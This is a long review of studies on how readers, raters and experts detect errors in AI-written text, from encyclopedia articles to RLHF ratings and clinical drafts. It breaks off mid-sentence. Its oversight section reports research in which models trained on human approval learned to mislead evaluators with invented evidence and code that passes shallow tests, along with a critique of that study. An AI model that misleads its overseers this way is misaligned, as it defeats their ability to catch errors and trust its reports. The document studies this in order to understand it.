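Some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed. This kind of checking, called content vigilance, gives beginners little protection. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did. Participants with less trust in the chatbot correctly reported errors more often.

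Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. The errors lowered practice scores most among women and people with little prior knowledge of statistics. Li suggests that students might use such a chatbot after they have learned the basics, but people tend to use encyclopedias as a first introduction to a subject.

If readers of a Grokipedia article with seven false claims had a 15% chance of catching each one, they would find about one on average, and just under a third would find none. The 15% rate is only slightly better than the 10% in the earlier illustration, even though Li's participants had a bonus, a textbook and instructions to look for problems.

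Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, then tested one version of the chatbot that gave shorter answers and another that always expressed uncertainty. Shorter answers helped people detect errors that involved a logical fallacy, but didn't lead them to consult other resources more. Shorter text wouldn't necessarily help readers detect a wrong date in an encyclopedia, since that error involves no fallacy.

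Li's chatbot, which constantly expressed uncertainty, made people less likely to adopt wrong answers but had mixed effects on learning. A chatbot that hedges every answer doesn't help people tell which ones are wrong, and people who stop using it lose the right answers too. A notice on every page of an encyclopedia saying that it may contain errors would have the same weakness. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people were better at judging answers when the model's wording matched its internal confidence.

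A source that is always wrong may do less damage than one that is sometimes wrong. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues had 252 people work on twelve mathematics problems. Three groups received feedback from a language model, with errors in none, half or all of the cases, and a fourth group received no feedback. Everyone answered the same test questions before and after.

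People who received entirely correct feedback improved significantly more than those who received none, and so did people whose feedback was always wrong. The group with half-wrong feedback did not. The always-wrong group also spent more time on the problems and reported more confusion than people without feedback. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the mistakes and thought harder as a result. Mistakes are easier to notice in mathematics because learners can rework a problem to see whether an explanation makes sense.

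These results don't prove that half-wrong feedback is worse than feedback that is always wrong. Learners rated the feedback as less accurate when more of it was wrong, and those who already knew more mathematics were better at recognising bad feedback. But even the half-wrong feedback was far less reliable than Grokipedia, whose few errors are unlikely to make readers work things out for themselves.

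### Readers who know the subject

People can miss errors in text about a subject they are studying. Dang and Nguyen, in *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction*, examined the coursework of 211 second-year economics and management students at a British business school. One question required them to identify factual errors in material written by ChatGPT, and only 20% succeeded. The companion paper, *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations*, reports that the subject was econometrics and the model was GPT-3.5. The students had plenty of resources, wanted a good mark, and could tell from the question that there were errors to find.

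Engineering students at Duke University did far better. In *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) used errors that GPT-5.1 had made on its own. They gave the model screenshots of 46 standard physics questions, 100 times each, and picked two questions that it usually got wrong in the same way. They then showed a wrong solution to each, along with two correct solutions, to 38 students who had taken or were taking a relevant course.

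The students rejected the wrong solutions 92% of the time (70 of 76 judgements) and the correct ones 21% of the time (16 of 76). Their d′ was about 2.2, higher than the 1.8 that Rapp's students achieved when looking for errors in a story. Only two of the solutions were wrong, so the result may depend heavily on which questions the researchers picked.

The difference in task probably explains much of the gap between the two groups of students. Each physics question was multiple choice, so the engineers could solve it themselves and compare answers. A guess would also be right half the time. The business students had to find the error in a written answer, where a guess would rarely be right.

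People also find errors well when they have just seen what the text describes. Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, showed 27 people a picture for six seconds, then a one-sentence description written by a small AI model. Half of the 120 descriptions contained an error, such as a wrong number of objects. People judged 84% of the descriptions correctly.

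The researchers also recorded electrical activity in the participants' brains. Wrong words that people caught produced stronger responses than correct words, starting about a tenth of a second after the word appeared. These early responses are associated with attention. Wrong words that people missed didn't produce the same increase. People therefore seem not to register missed errors as odd, which fits the RI-Val model of validation. The recordings can't show whether lapses of attention caused people to miss the errors.

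| Study | Task | What readers could compare the text with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Report errors while learning statistics from a chatbot | A textbook and the web, if they chose to look | About 15% chance of reporting an error |
| Dang and Nguyen | Identify errors in a ChatGPT answer for coursework | Course materials and what they had learned | 20% of students succeeded |
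| Zhu and colleagues | Judge whether a sentence fits a picture | The picture they had just seen | 84% of all judgements correct |
| Deutsch and Oca | Accept or reject a physics solution | Their own solution to the problem | 92% of wrong solutions rejected, and 21% of correct ones |

People did well when they knew the right answer, or could work it out, when they judged the text. Motivation doesn't explain the pattern, since the two groups with the poorest results had a bonus or a mark to gain.

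Even an expert may need more than general knowledge of the field to spot an error. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, one AI-written summary of a simulated patient's records stated that a diabetes treatment was increased because the patient's blood sugar was worsening. A clinician caught the error by reading the full record, which showed that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the drug. The false explanation is medically sensible, so a doctor without the record would have no reason to question it. Many errors in biographies, including some in Adair's entry, are plausible in the same way.

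### Trust and experience with chatbots

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) examined how well people found correct information when a chatbot's first answer was wrong. The odds of ending up with the right answer fell by about 31% for each additional point of trust in the chatbot and rose by about 51% for each additional point of chatbot literacy. When the chatbot was right, the odds rose with trust. Trust therefore seems to act mainly as a response bias, making people more likely to accept the chatbot's answers whether they are right or wrong.

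Studies conflict on whether experience with chatbots helps people notice errors. In Li's statistics course, people with less chatbot experience reported fewer errors. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* found no relation between how often people used chatbots and how credible they found false health claims in a chatbot conversation. Deutsch and Oca found that students who used AI more were less accurate at judging the physics solutions, with a correlation of −0.36.

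This last result may not support Maynard's prediction that sophisticated users are more vulnerable. The students' scores counted all four judgements, and in 16 of the 22 mistakes they rejected a correct solution, so heavy users may have been too suspicious rather than too trusting.

Deutsch and Oca also asked students how confident they were in their ability to detect AI hallucinations, which is close to asking whether they read machine text critically. Confident students did slightly worse, but the correlation of −0.30 was not quite significant (p = .066). The sample was small and the same problem with the scores applies, so this is weak evidence that confidence is harmful, but there is no sign that confident students were better at the task.

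### Warned readers and rare errors

In most of these experiments, people knew that they should look for errors. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested whether an explicit warning adds anything. They had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each of 54 general questions, one true, one with subtle fabrications and one with blatant ones. In one case, the subtle version changed the correct colour, white, to "pale violet", while the blatant version changed it to neon green and claimed that the world's space agencies were keeping this secret. Each of the 419 participants rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each kind. For half of them, every answer came with a notice that it might contain inaccurate information.

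The notice made people rate both subtly and blatantly false answers as less accurate, without significantly changing their ratings of true ones. General warnings often fail to improve discernment in this way, but the improvement was small. Whether an answer was true, subtly false or blatantly false accounted for 59% of the relevant variation in ratings, and the interaction between this and the warning accounted for about 1%. All participants had to rate the accuracy of every answer, so even the unwarned group had a reminder to think about accuracy. Readers without that reminder might benefit more from the notice, or might start to ignore it after a few articles.

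Errors are also much more common in these experiments than in ordinary machine-written text. Two thirds of the answers in Nahar's study were false, as were half of the physics solutions and half of the picture descriptions. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that human tutors flagged factual errors in five of the 3,617 messages that an AI tutor drafted. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study in which clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from AI-written medical notes. That rate is close to the 1.8% of claims refuted in the Grokipedia audit.

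Rare errors are harder to catch even for a reader whose discernment stays the same. Suppose Deutsch and Oca's students read an article with 370 claims, seven of them false, and judged each claim as well as they judged the physics solutions. They would catch six of the seven errors, but they would also doubt about 76 true claims. Few people would keep reading like that. A reader who wants to make as few wrong judgements as possible, and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, should set their response bias at

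c = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′,

where p is the share of claims that are false. If half the claims are false, c is 0, and a reader with a d′ of 2.2 catches about 87% of the errors. If 1.8% are false, c rises to about 1.8, and the same reader catches only about 25%.

When half the material in an experiment is false, readers will usually detect a larger share of the errors than people who know the subject equally well would in ordinary reading.

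### From chatbots to encyclopedia articles

People seem to judge information better on a static page than in a conversation, which favours reference works. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants received short texts on general knowledge as an encyclopedia entry, as a chatbot's on-screen answer, or through a voice assistant, with the same wording in each format. For half of the topics, the text contained several factual errors or contradicted itself.

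In both experiments, people distinguished accurate from inaccurate texts better when they read them as encyclopedia entries than when they heard them. The advantage of encyclopedia entries over typed chatbot answers was significant only in the second experiment. Using the names Wikipedia, ChatGPT and Alexa made no difference compared with unbranded versions.

*Trusting health information*, a study of health claims, found a larger gap. It showed 405 participants the same four texts as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum discussion, and they rated each text's credibility from 1 to 5. True texts scored 0.99 points higher than false ones in the article format, 0.53 in the conversation and 0.37 in the forum. People rated the true texts about equally in all three formats, so the difference came from the false ones. There were only two false texts, and one recommended urine therapy.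 The formats also differed in other ways, such as the article's photograph and a forum username that suggested medical expertise.

Li's figure of 15% may therefore be somewhat too low for the same errors on an encyclopedia page. A chatbot that writes an article on request combines the two formats, and neither study tested this. Static text is also unlikely to help readers much in checking a fact they have never heard of. Its main advantage may be that people can reread it, which helps them notice contradictions. Anderl and colleagues mixed contradictions with factual errors in the same texts, so we can't tell from their results which kind people caught.

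The length of encyclopedia articles makes them hard for readers to check. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people checked data-driven articles using software that suggested claims to investigate and offered several ways to check them. They each reached a verdict on six claims in sessions averaging 24 minutes, or about one claim every four minutes. At that rate, an article with 370 claims would take about 25 hours to check.

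*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans and found that most knew AI makes mistakes and that many reported checking its output, for example against other online resources. Of the 63 students surveyed in *AI Hallucination from Students’ Perspective* (2026), some relied on intuition to find errors, while others checked outside sources or asked the model again. Asking the model again can reveal an error only if its answer changes. On two of the mechanics questions that Deutsch and Oca used, GPT-5.1 gave the same wrong answer all 100 times.

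If conscientious readers pick six claims at random from 370, seven of which are false, they have an 11% chance of picking at least one false claim. To do much better, they need a way to tell which claims are worth checking.

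## Checking claims outside the text

A reader who looks a claim up doesn't need to know the answer already. Close reading means staying on a page to examine its reasoning, references and design, while lateral reading means leaving to look up the page and its claims in other sources.

### Historians, students and fact-checkers

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites while thinking aloud. The researchers reminded participants at the start of each task that they could leave a site whenever they liked.

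In one task, participants compared two articles about bullying. The first came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The second came from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of perhaps 200 to 500 members that split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. In another task, participants evaluated minimumwage.com, which belongs to a self-described nonpartisan research institute. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels created both the site and the institute.

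| | Fact-checkers (10) | Historians (10) | Students (25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the College's opening page | 10 | 8 | 16 |
| Average time before leaving it | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Average score for judging the College's site, out of 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Traced the wage site to the public relations firm | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Average time taken by those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

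All the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable than the College. Fifteen of the students chose the College, and five historians wouldn't commit themselves.

Looking elsewhere first made one fact-checker a better close reader. He spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for the organisation's name and reading about it on Wikipedia. When he returned to the article, he recognised its advice that "no group should be singled out" as a likely argument against protecting gay pupils in particular. He said he would never have known this from the article alone.

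Seven historians commented on the references in the College's article, mostly citing them as a reason to trust it. The ten references included two Yahoo News blogs and an online dictionary. Although historians are trained to question documents, these historians responded much like people who trust a chatbot's answer slightly more when it has citations, even random ones.

Leaving the opening page wasn't enough. Many students clicked on other parts of the same site that interested them. One historian searched for minimumwage.com, but typed the name as separate words and got a page of results from the organisation she was trying to investigate.

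In a third task, participants had to find out who had paid for a lawsuit. The students found a name fastest, averaging 1 minute 42 seconds to the fact-checkers' 2 minutes 8 seconds. But the fact-checkers scored 3.6 out of 4 for the quality of their evidence, while the students scored 2.3. The fact-checkers read through the search results before clicking any, which Wineburg and McGrew call "click restraint", and confirmed the name in a second source.

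The groups were small, and two of the historians worked much like the fact-checkers. The researchers had also chosen some sites that conceal who is behind them, where lateral reading should help most. Grokipedia doesn't conceal its origins. Someone who looked it up would soon learn that a language model writes it and that reviewers have found errors. They would then know roughly how far to trust the site, but to find out which of an article's 370 or so claims were false, they would have to look up the individual claims.

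### Teaching people to leave the page

Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, combined 64 controlled studies of teaching people to assess sources, with 17,120 participants in total. Fourteen tested training in lateral reading, which had an average effect of 0.55 standard deviations, enough to put the average trained person ahead of about 71% of untrained people. Other approaches, such as teaching people to question documents as historians do, had average effects between 0.35 and 0.42, but the margins of error overlap.

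Results varied widely. Fendt and colleagues expect the effect of lateral reading in a new study to fall between −0.34 and 1.44, which implies about one result in ten would be negative. Across all approaches, training changed how people searched (0.51) more than how well they judged credibility (0.29).

These averages may be too high. About 51% of the reported effects were statistically significant, but Fendt and colleagues estimated in one test that only 16% of all the effects researchers had measured would be (with a range of 6% to 32%). A gap like that usually means that disappointing results went unpublished, though Fendt and colleagues consider such publication bias unlikely.

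A large trial with ordinary adults found less benefit. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* tested two short strategies on a representative sample of 2,666 people in Germany. One group learned to investigate news outlets by lateral reading, and another learned to search for evidence about particular claims. Both became slightly better at telling reliable from unreliable material, though some of the gains could have been due to chance. Two weeks later all the groups had improved, even the untrained one, and there was no longer a distinguishable difference between them. By contrast, most of the studies in the meta-analysis took place in schools and universities, and half of the training programmes lasted at least 90 minutes.

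In the most direct comparison of the two methods, lateral reading worked better than close reading. *Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions* reports an experiment with 1,336 people. Participants who learned close reading, looking for warning signs in the content of a news item such as unusual formatting, became more sceptical of true and false news alike. Those who learned lateral reading, consulting outside sources, believed more of the true news and less of the false.

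### When a search helps and when it misleads

Amalia Donovan's *You Could Look it up* (2020) tested whether being able to search the web stops people from repeating errors they have read. People read stories containing true and false statements about the real world, then answered questions on the same facts. They gave the stories' false answers less often when they could search while answering. The result held in a second experiment with different people, whose screens Donovan recorded. A third experiment tried to get people to search more often.

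Donovan's participants searched when they had a question to answer, rather than while reading, so they already knew which fact they needed. The questions were also about general knowledge, for which a search engine usually returns the right answer.

Searching can also make people more skeptical of misleading material they already doubt. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos before and after looking for information online. Their average credibility rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9.

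The results are worse for news stories. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, with or without encouragement to search for information about them. Six professional fact-checkers judged the articles at the same time. The table shows, in percentage points, how searching changed the share of people who rated an article as true.

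| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. As 2, three to six months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As 2, articles on COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5. Separate groups, Google required | +10.7 | +15.0 |

In the first experiment, searching raised belief in false articles from about 30% to 36%. In the second, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false switched to "true" after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched to "false".

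When separate groups judged articles with or without searching, searching increased belief in true articles at least as much as in false ones, so its effect was much like that of repetition. When the same people judged an article before and after searching, belief increased more for false articles. But no group judged an article twice without searching, so some of that change may have come from being asked again.

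The fifth experiment recorded what Google showed people. Searches about false articles returned at least one unreliable news site for 38% of people, compared with 15% for true articles. People whose results contained a substantial share of unreliable sites believed false articles more often than people who hadn't searched, but people who saw only very reliable sites did not. The poor results may not have caused the mistaken beliefs, because people who got them may have differed in other ways, including how they searched.

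The wording of a search strongly affected whether it returned unreliable sites. When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of their searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. For a false article predicting an "engineered famine", 63% of searches that included that phrase returned an unreliable site, while none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" did. Only publishers of unreliable stories were using the phrase. Aslett and colleagues call such gaps in reliable coverage "data voids".

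Most facts in an encyclopedia aren't breaking news, but some are still hard to check by searching. Unlike a search for the largest planet, a search about a minor journalist's early career might fall into a data void, because few people have written about it. As with headlines, it's safer to search for the subject than for the claim. For example, a search for the career of PolitiFact's founder is more likely to reveal Grokipedia's mix-up than a search for a Bill Adair who managed the White Sox.

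### When the second source copies the first

Checking a claim against a second source helps most when that source reached its answer independently. AI systems already cite Grokipedia, so a reader who checks one of its claims with a chatbot may get the same article back in other words. DiResta and Robertson report that AI answers cite Grokipedia about once for every 70 citations of Wikipedia. Such circular checks are therefore still uncommon overall, but they may be more common on obscure subjects, which have fewer other pages to cite.

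Suppose that 98% of an article's claims are true, so the odds that any one of them is true are 49 to 1. A reader checks a claim against an independent source that would confirm it 95% of the time if it were true and repeat the same error 5% of the time if it were false. If the source confirms the claim, the odds rise nineteenfold, to 931 to 1. Confirmation from a source that copied the article would leave the odds at 49 to 1, because that source would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true.

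Usually the reader can't tell which kind of source they have found. If there is a 30% chance that it's a copy, its confirmation multiplies the odds by

(0.30 + 0.70 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05) ≈ 2.9,

which makes them about 141 to 1. Even a modest risk of copying removes most of the value of a second opinion.

Wikipedia isn't always an independent check either, because more than half of Grokipedia's early entries were adapted from it. Comparing the two can reveal what Grok changed, but it can't reveal a mistake that both contain, such as the one in the entry on the Indian power station.

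Skilled lateral readers can also be misled. Two of the three fact-checkers whose searches Wineburg and McGrew describe in detail went first to Wikipedia. If search engines put a machine-written encyclopedia where Wikipedia now appears, the same habit would lead people there. Fact-checkers might avoid it, because they look at where a result comes from before clicking. When a chatbot blends several sources into one answer, readers can't check where the information comes from unless they open its citations.

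### Checking with a language model

Many people look facts up with the same kind of system that writes the articles. *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (Terzimehić, Bühler and Kasneci, 2025) reports a survey of 776 people in Germany, 678 of whom used language models for learning. Of these learners, 63% used them for factual queries, although 68% said they had faced problems with misinformation. A factual query may be a first question rather than a check on something already read, so the survey doesn't show how many people verify claims this way. The participants came from an online research platform and had to be fluent in English, so they probably use such tools more than most Germans do.

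Some people check a model's answer with the same model. The engineering students in *AI Hallucination from Students’ Perspective* made 96 usable comments about how they identify AI errors. About 46% described some form of verification, and 30% of those relied on the model itself. Students asked it the same question again, or asked for its sources or how confident it was. Asking for sources is the most useful of these checks if the student then opens them.

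People rarely check claims outside the text. Ding's participants checked citations for only about a tenth of the answers that had any. They had nothing at stake, though, and might open more sources before making a medical or financial decision. In surveys such as the one by Kelley and colleagues, people report checking more often, but they may remember the few times they verified an answer and forget the rest.

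Grokipedia's early articles had roughly 160 references each. A reader who spent a minute on each reference would need more than two and a half hours to check whether the sources support the article, and still wouldn't know whether the sources themselves are right.

### What a spot check can show

Nobody can check a whole encyclopedia, but a reader can check a few claims and judge the rest by the result. If a share p of a large work's claims is false and a reader checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one error is

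1 − (1 − p)^n.

Each checked claim has a probability of 1 − p of being true, so the probability that all n are true is (1 − p)^n.

| Share of claims that are false | 10 checks | 50 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | more than 99.9% |
| 1.8% | 17% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 78% |

A reader who checks ten claims will usually find no errors, even in a work where one claim in 20 is false. A reader who checks fifty will probably find an error in that work, but has only a 22% chance of finding one if one claim in 200 is false.

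The formula assumes that checking a false claim always exposes the error. If it does so only with probability s, perhaps because some of the sources are copies, p becomes s × p. When 5% of claims are false and checking exposes 60% of the errors, a reader who checks ten claims has a 26% chance of finding at least one error, instead of 40%.

Readers can also overestimate what a clean result shows. If n random checks find no errors, the true share of false claims could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After fifty clean checks, the error rate could still be nearly 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 clean checks, or 20 hours at four minutes each, which is roughly the pace of the people who checked articles with special software.

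The checks must also be random, but readers rarely choose claims at random. They tend to check the opening paragraphs, which in Grokipedia are the most similar to Wikipedia, or facts they half remember, which a model is more likely to get right.

Even a perfect sample only estimates how reliable a work is, and doesn't show which unchecked claims are false. Suppose a guide makes 10,000 claims, of which 500 are false. Fifty random checks will find two or three false claims on average. The reader will then have good reason to distrust the guide, but won't know where the other 497 or so errors are.

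### Which claims to check

A reader can check every claim, a random sample, or only the claims they are about to act on. The table compares these choices for an article with 370 claims, seven of them false. It assumes that the reader will act on three claims, which are no more likely to be false than the others, and that each check takes four minutes and has an 80% chance of catching an error.

| What the reader checks | Time | Errors found, on average | Chance of acting on at least one false claim |
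|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 5.6% |
| 50 claims at random | 3 hours 20 minutes | 0.8 | 5.0% |
| Every claim | about 25 hours | 5.6 | 1.1% |
| Only the three claims | 12 minutes | 0.05 | 1.1% |

Checking the three claims protects the reader's decisions as well as checking all 370, in less than a hundredth of the time. Checking a random sample hardly protects those decisions, because the sample probably won't include the claims that matter. A random sample is useful for deciding whether to consult the work at all. An outside auditor can check one sample on behalf of all readers, as Saeed and Razniewski did for Grokipedia.

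Not every claim that a reader acts on is worth checking. If L is the cost of acting on the claim when it is false and c is the cost of a check, checking pays when

p × s × L > c.

When 1.8% of claims are false and a four-minute check catches 80% of errors, checking a claim is worthwhile only if being wrong about it would be as bad for the reader as losing more than about four and a half hours. A drug dose easily meets that standard, but an actor's birthplace usually doesn't. If only 0.5% of claims were false, the threshold would rise to nearly 17 hours.

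Readers who check only the claims they will act on may miss some, because people don't always know when they are acting on something they read. The table leaves out this weakness. A false detail may come up in conversation months later, or affect how a reader judges a person or a policy, without the reader ever facing a decision that would prompt a search.

None of these methods catches omissions. A reader looking for them needs a second account of the subject by someone who didn't work from the first. Reading one takes longer than checking three claims, but it can reveal what the article left out and some of what it got wrong.

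## What this means for human oversight of AI models

Many people besides encyclopedia readers have to judge machine-written text. Developers pay people to rate a model's answers and then train the model on those ratings. Doctors and programmers review a model's drafts before they send or run them. Auditors read a model's reports and decide whether the findings are sound. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI systems in 26 fields, which found that 74% of the systems relied mainly on human evaluation. An error these people miss ends up in the training data, the patient's inbox or the auditor's decision.

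Readers miss many errors, but overseers may miss fewer. They are often experts, they are usually paid, they know the model can be wrong, and they may have tools for checking it. Expertise seems to matter more than pay or instructions. Li's statistics learners had a bonus and instructions to report problems, and still missed most of the chatbot's errors. Deutsch and Oca's engineering students, who could solve the problems themselves, rejected nearly all the wrong solutions.

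### Ratings used in training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or compare a language model's answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters approve of wrong answers that sound right, the language model can earn a higher score by sounding right.

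In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides errors from raters. They told five models to answer some prompts cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and others with authority. Crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google and mark whether each response contained a factual error. The researchers then checked a sample themselves.

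| Style of response | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 responses in each style and knew what they were testing, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between the two groups is too large for that to explain. Lack of time probably explains much of it. Crowdworkers earned 60 pence for each pair of responses and a median of just over £13 an hour, so they typically spent under three minutes checking two responses for seven kinds of error.

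A separate group rated the responses' overall quality. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the responses seemed, so a model trained on those ratings might learn to sound more assertive.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to observe this. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then hired people to judge the output from before and after training. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements. They had ten minutes to judge a program and three minutes to judge an answer about a story of roughly 3,700 words, far more than most people can read in that time.

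Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their work more often. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and in another from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, it rose by 18 percentage points. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try.

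These results are weaker evidence about ordinary training than they first seemed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that it cut the stories off very early. Between 86% and 88% of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer the question, and the reward model was never given the story. Training under those conditions can teach a model to be persuasive but not to be right. When the researchers reran one version with full stories and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

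They didn't repeat the human part of the study, and they accept that training on people's approval gives models an incentive to mislead. Wen's study therefore still shows that paid evaluators who had the stories in front of them, but too little time to use them, accepted most of the wrong answers from a model trained to persuade. Whether ordinary training produces such a model depends on whether the people or programs that score its answers can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

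### Raters with an AI assistant

Developers can also give raters an AI assistant. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 items. The tasks included spotting unsafe plans by AI agents, detecting lies and judging factual claims. The researchers took the most common answer among three raters as the human verdict.

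Without help, the raters were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's model Sonnet on 65.3%, but on 12.7% of all items the raters were right and Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0%, so ordinary people could in principle correct more than a third of Sonnet's errors.

The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers, each with a short rationale. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident of, and raters could edit those answers.

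| Raters' accuracy | With Sonnet's candidate answers | With Gemini's filled-in parts |
|---|---|---|
| Items that model got wrong by itself | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Items that model got right by itself | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |
| All items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |

Overall accuracy hardly changes because the gains and losses nearly cancel. For Sonnet, the change is 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1, or about −0.8 points. A company that measured only overall accuracy would see little difference, even though its raters had stopped correcting more than two fifths of the model errors they used to correct.

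When Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but the right one was also on the list, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time on a set of deceptive statements and 16% of the time on a set about emotional conversations. Picking at random would have found it at least a third of the time. The raters couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so its wrong favourites must have looked more convincing than the right answers.

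Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so other differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the change. The assistants also couldn't search the web, which probably made their help worse on factual questions.

### Automation bias and drafts

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Shi's comparison measures this bias fairly directly, because it shows how often similar people got the same items right without the machine's suggestion.

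Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the Act's term for the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Under the Act as passed in 2024, this requirement would apply to most such systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as December 2027. Awareness is a modest goal, because general warnings have done little to help readers find particular errors.

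Doctors who answer patients' messages are a good test because they know the subject and are responsible for what they send. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies, four of which contained errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 did not adequately address the errors. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

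If those ranges apply to each faulty draft, seven to nine physicians sent it unchanged, and another four to eight edited it but left the error in or corrected it inadequately. A hospital that treated edits as proof of careful review would wrongly count the second group as careful reviewers. Three quarters of the physicians said the drafts were safe.

All the physicians worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many would have made similar mistakes writing from scratch. It was also a simulation, and clinicians seem much more selective in practice. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts available to them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that few clinicians in real pilots adopted the drafts, and those who did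 nearly always had to edit them.

Many errors never reach patients because clinicians throw the draft away, but that also removes much of the reason for having drafts. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than they would have spent writing the reply. A hospital that wants to save time will press its doctors to review drafts faster, and so to accept more of them.

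Programmers can test code as well as read it, but they have to choose the right tests. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

### Experts looking for rare errors

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested reviewers who were well placed to catch an AI system's errors. Twelve paid experts with teaching experience first watched and scored 12 teaching videos themselves. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and were told "the assistant can be wrong—verify, don't copy". The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and counted only changes that an expert could recognise as wrong from the video.

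The experts caught 44% of these planted errors, even though the errors were large and the experts had the evidence to catch them. They also wrongly objected to 10% of the sound scores. Together, these rates give a d′ of about 1.13, almost the same as Reader B's in the worked example. The experts' own scores moved closer to the reference scores after they saw the AI's comments, but the researchers had used those comments when setting the reference scores, which may exaggerate the improvement.

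About a quarter of the scores in that comparison were wrong. In visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, people miss targets more often when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It seems to happen largely because people become less willing to report a target, which is reasonable if nearly every alarm is false.

Text reviewers face the same pressure. Suppose that a missed error is k times as bad as a false alarm, and that a share p of claims is false. The best response bias for the reviewer is then

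c = ln[(1 − p) ÷ (k × p)] ÷ d′.

The table applies this to a reviewer with the experts' d′ of 1.13.

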